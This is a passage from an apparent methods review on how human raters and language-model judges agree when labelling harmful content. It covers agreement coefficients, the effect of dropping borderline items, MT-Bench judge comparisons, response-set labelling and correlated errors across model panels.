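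In Onuoha and colleagues' counts, French has the most resources of the three languages but the smallest share of slices with an agreement figure. These counts do not support the claim in their introduction that agreement is most often missing for the language with the fewest resources. One French resource could not have reported agreement between raters, because it relies on an automatic toxicity score and has no human harm labels.

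The published values are also hard to compare. Both Hausa figures are free-marginal, which means that chance agreement depends only on the number of labels, as in Bennett's S. The 0.75 is for posts labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral, and with three labels it corresponds to 83% agreement. If 80% of the labels were "neutral" and the rest were split evenly, the same agreement would give a Scott's pi of only 0.51. The 0.66 measures agreement about sentiment, not harm.

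The lowest value, 0.13, comes from XTREMESPEECH, a careful project that recruited local fact-checkers to judge whether Kenyan posts were derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories rather than the raters, noting that agreement was higher where researchers from the language community had designed the categories, and lowest where a scale made for comparing countries was applied to one country. Their explanation is plausible and fits the other evidence that degrees of harm are hard to agree on, but it remains a guess because there are only six figures, from projects that differed in their posts, raters and coefficients.

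Some teams have a good reason not to measure agreement. A second label requires another person to read the abusive text, and prolonged exposure can harm raters. Onuoha and colleagues accept this reason, which applies to at least one dataset they examined. But they also point out that the pressure to protect raters is greatest in languages that few people are available to label, so labels in those languages are checked the least.

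A team can reduce this conflict by having a second person label a random sample, such as 500 of 5,000 posts. If both labels are equally common and the raters agree on 85% of the sample, kappa is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.64 to 0.76. That is precise enough for most purposes, but a team would need a larger sample if harm were rare.

Four of the Swahili datasets draw on an overlapping pool of tweets, which their teams labelled under different schemes. Their agreement figures therefore provide less evidence than four independent results would. However, researchers could compare the labels that shared tweets received under different schemes to find out how much judgements of harm depend on the categories raters are given.

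### Choosing clear-cut items

Teams can raise agreement by excluding difficult items. Ji and colleagues let raters withdraw items that depended on personal preference or required expert knowledge. Their examples mostly concern comparisons, such as two pieces of creative writing where neither is clearly better, so the rule may have removed few harm labels. But such a rule could easily remove a chemistry answer that only a specialist can recognise as dangerous.

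Removing borderline items can also change which classifier looks best. Suppose a test set contains 800 clear responses, on which raters agree 98% of the time, and 200 borderline ones, on which they agree 60% of the time. Half the labels are "unsafe" in each group. Overall agreement is about 90%, and kappa is 0.81. If the team drops the borderline responses, kappa rises to 0.96. Now suppose it tests two classifiers against its considered reading of the policy:

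| | Correct on clear responses | Correct on borderline responses | Correct on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 99% | 55% | 90.2% |
| Classifier B | 98% | 75% | 93.4% |

A scores one percentage point higher than B on the filtered test but three points lower on the full test, because 90 of A's 98 mistakes are on the borderline responses. A company that chose A because of its score on the cleaner labels would get the worse classifier. BabelSafe's raters matched its labels less often near the policy boundary, and people who want to get around a filter have good reason to look for requests there.

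Clear-cut items are still the right choice for testing whether a model meets a minimum standard. If a classifier misses a response that everyone considers dangerous, its developer cannot blame a disputed label. A mistake on a response that divided the raters is much weaker evidence of a fault.

*CourtGuard* includes a test on 50 responses that experts confirmed were all harmful. Two classifiers, xGuard and the middle-sized version of ShieldGemma, flagged none of them. Disagreement over borderline labels can't explain those misses. WildGuard flagged all 50.

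The same test cannot show how good WildGuard is beyond that minimum. WildGuard's accuracy was only 66% on a sample of real conversations from the ToxicChat dataset, though some of the drop may be because ToxicChat's labels follow a different definition of harm. All 50 responses in the first test were harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would also have scored 100%, which is why a minimum test needs clearly harmless items as well.

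A team can keep both clear and borderline items and report them separately. It can set a pass mark close to 100% for the clear items. For the borderline items, it can publish how many raters chose each label, and score classifiers against a policy ruling only where one exists. It should also report how many items it removed for being unclear.

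## What does it mean when a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other?

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many teams now have a language model label data or compare responses instead. Papers often justify using such a model, called a judge, by reporting that it matched people more often than people matched each other. Sometimes the model is a better rater than a typical person, but often the two agreement rates measure different things.

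### The claim in MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made an influential early version of the claim. People and GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper concludes that GPT-4's judgements closely match those of most people.

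The comparison is fair in that both percentages compare individual judges, but a model can score higher than people just by predicting the popular answer. In the earlier example where people split 84 to 16 on every item, two people agreed 73% of the time, while a model that always gave the more common answer matched a random person 84% of the time. If the split reflects taste, such a model is useful for predicting what most users will like, but it is no better than people at recognising a good answer.

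Both percentages also leave out ties, which favours a judge that often fails to decide. Suppose people have a clear preference on 100 pairs. One judge decides all 100 and matches people on 85. Another decides only the easiest 40, matching people on 34, and calls the other 60 ties. With ties left out, both judges score 85%. If ties count as mismatches, the second judge's score drops to 34%. The same paper reports a similar pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. Other judge models agreed with people about as often as GPT-4 did when ties were left out, but GPT-4 gave many more decisive verdicts.

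The 85% also depends on which chatbots were compared. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for ones of very different quality. Others may leave out these conditions when they cite the result. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, says only that GPT-4 judges match human preferences about 80% of the time, close to the level of agreement between people.

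### Why a majority is easier to match

Many papers measure how often the model agrees with the majority label of several people, then compare that figure with agreement between two individuals. This favours the model because a majority vote cancels many individual mistakes.

In an earlier example, two raters who each made independent mistakes on 10% of yes/no items agreed on 82% of them. The majority vote of three such raters is right on 97.2% of items. A model that also makes independent mistakes on 10% of items will match that majority on 0.972 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.1 ≈ 88% of them. The model looks six percentage points better than the raters, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

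A model that is less accurate than the raters can still match their majority label as often as two raters match each other. A model that was right on only 84% of items would do so, at 82%. Adding raters widens the gap between the model's agreement with the majority and the raters' agreement with each other. A model with 90% accuracy would match the majority of nine raters on 90% of items, while any two of those raters would still agree on only 82%.

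### Scoring people and the model in the same way

For a fair comparison, the team leaves out each person in turn, takes the majority label of the others, and scores both the omitted person and the model against it on the same items. With four raters like those above, the omitted person and the equally accurate model would each match the majority of the other three on 88% of items.

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of this kind. Three raters looked for critical failures in instructions written by language models, meaning errors that would stop a reader from reaching the goal, such as a recipe that omits cooking times. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.273 in the pilots. It rose to 0.593 on 200 new items after the team improved the training and chose the three raters with a qualification test. The labels were almost evenly balanced, so two raters must have agreed on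 about 80% of items.

GPT-5 matched the raters' majority on 83.0% of items, so the unfair comparison would have put it ahead of people, 83% to 80%. When Chang and colleagues left out each rater in turn, the raters scored between 84.7% and 88.5%. GPT-5 was therefore slightly behind all three raters, and the paper describes its performance as comparable to an individual rater's.

That conclusion may be too modest, because the raters were probably scored on easier items than the model was. When one of the three raters is left out, the other two have no majority if they disagree. The published alpha implies that the three raters split on about 61 of the 200 items. The raters' average score would be about 87% if the team dropped items on which the remaining two disagreed, and about 80% if it counted those items as half a match. Only the 87% figure fits the published range.

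Each rater's score therefore seems to cover only the 160 or so items on which the other two agreed, while GPT-5's covers all 200. On the raters' items, GPT-5 could have scored anywhere from about 79% to 93%, depending on which items it got wrong. It probably scored above 83.0% on them, since items people agree on tend to be easier. A fourth rater would have prevented this problem by leaving three people to vote each time.

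A model that is as accurate as one rater can't replace a panel. If three raters are each right on 90% of items and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right on 97%. Running a model with the same accuracy three times improves little on 90% if it gives much the same answers each time.

### People checking labels that models made

The 81.6% human agreement figure in *BabelSafe* is easy to misread because it measures how often individual people matched labels made by models. Five language models labeled whether each item broke a particular safety rule, and the team kept only items on which at least four agreed. Ten people, shown the same rule and its risk category, then judged each of 1,040 sampled items.

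The 81.6% does not show how often people agreed with each other, because very different levels of agreement could produce it. If each person had an 81.6% chance of matching the label on every item, two people would agree about 70% of the time, which would suggest inconsistent raters. If everyone matched the label on the same 81.6% of items and rejected it on the rest, people would always agree with each other. Nearly a fifth of the labels would then contradict a unanimous human panel, which would suggest faulty labels.

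For model responses, individual answers matched the models' label 72.6% of the time, and the panel majority matched it on 82.7% of responses. If each answer had independently had a 72.6% chance of matching, the majority would have matched on about 89% of responses, so people's objections seem to have been concentrated on certain responses. On about 45 of the 260 sampled responses, at least half the panel rejected the models' label. Either those labels are wrong or many people misunderstood the rule, and the team could find out which by having experts review them.

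The labelling was prescriptive, so even a perfect match would not show that people considered the items harmful. The sample also excluded every item on which the models had disagreed substantially, and people might have found many of those difficult too.

### Items with more than one defensible label

Using match rates assumes that each item has one correct label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when several labels are reasonable, such as when a comment is toxic in one cultural setting but not in another. They compare forced choice, where raters must pick one label, with response sets, where raters mark every label they consider reasonable. With a response set, a yes/no question has three possible answers: yes, no or both.

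Forced-choice labels reflect both people's opinions and how they tend to choose when in doubt. Suppose 30% of people consider a comment clearly toxic, 20% consider it clearly harmless and 50% find both labels reasonable. If four fifths of the undecided people choose "toxic", 70% of the labels will be "toxic". If only one fifth of them do, the share will be 40%. Under the common rule that a comment is toxic if at least half of its labels are "toxic", the same opinions would produce opposite final labels.

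As a result, a team can choose the wrong judge model. Suppose people consider 60 of 100 comments clear and find either label reasonable for the other 40. When forced to choose one label, they call all 40 toxic. The table compares two possible judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear comments | 60 | 45 |
| Recognises that both labels fit the other 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Its forced choice on those 40 | Harmless | Toxic |
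| Match with people under forced choice | 60% | 85% |
| Match with people on response sets | 100% | 85% |

A forced-choice test would select judge B, even though judge B mislabels 15 clear comments and judge A mislabels none. If the company wants to remove only clearly toxic comments, it should use judge A and ask it for every reasonable label.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The model selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels. A "maybe" option could provide the same information as a response set if raters always used it when both labels seemed reasonable. A weakness of response sets is that a careless rater can mark both labels on everything. The mathematical model behind the method also assumes that all raters make mistakes and resolve doubts at the same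 rates, which may not be true.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Jin and colleagues had three doctoral students and six models judge the same pairs of responses. The students agreed with each other on 77–80% of pairs, the models agreed with individual students on 74–90%, and the models agreed with each other on 90–96%. The models' agreement with the students gives some support to the paper's conclusion that the models reflect human preferences, although all six models agreed less with one student than with the other two. The models' agreement with each other adds little, because they may have made the same mistakes, but some teams treat such agreement as further evidence that the labels are right.

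Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models wrongly accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two safety models each pass 10% of unsafe responses. If their errors were independent, 1% of unsafe responses would get past both. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, that share would rise to 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%, so the second model would also pass nearly half of the unsafe responses that the first one missed.

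Measured correlations are often about that high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies made them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that models from different providers shared confident mistakes more often than chance would predict.

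This affects models used as judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculates how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives:

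effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

The nine models were therefore worth about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On a test of preferences between two responses, the panel was worth 2.0 independent votes. By the same formula, five models with a correlation of 0.39 are also worth about two votes. If the five models behind BabelSafe's labels were similarly correlated, requiring four of them to agree was a much weaker check than it appears.

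Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sets of sentences, while the nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5. Ambiguous items are not the main reason for the models' low figure, because the models were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people had agreed. Some of their "errors" may still have been reasonable answers, since people disagreed about many items. Newer models have since overtaken these nine, but Kim and colleagues' findings give little reason to expect that greater accuracy alone will make errors more independent.

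Choosing models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either, and it helps little if the added model makes more mistakes of its own. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with published weights on true and false claims, and up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They also trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

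Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and whether it is smaller. If two models answer yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. A safety team could similarly ask whether a response breaks a rule and, separately, whether it complies. The check cannot detect models that are consistently wrong, for example if both answer yes when asked whether a dangerous response complies and no when asked whether it breaks the rule. To find those errors, people have to label a random sample of the items on which the models agree, without seeing the models' answers.
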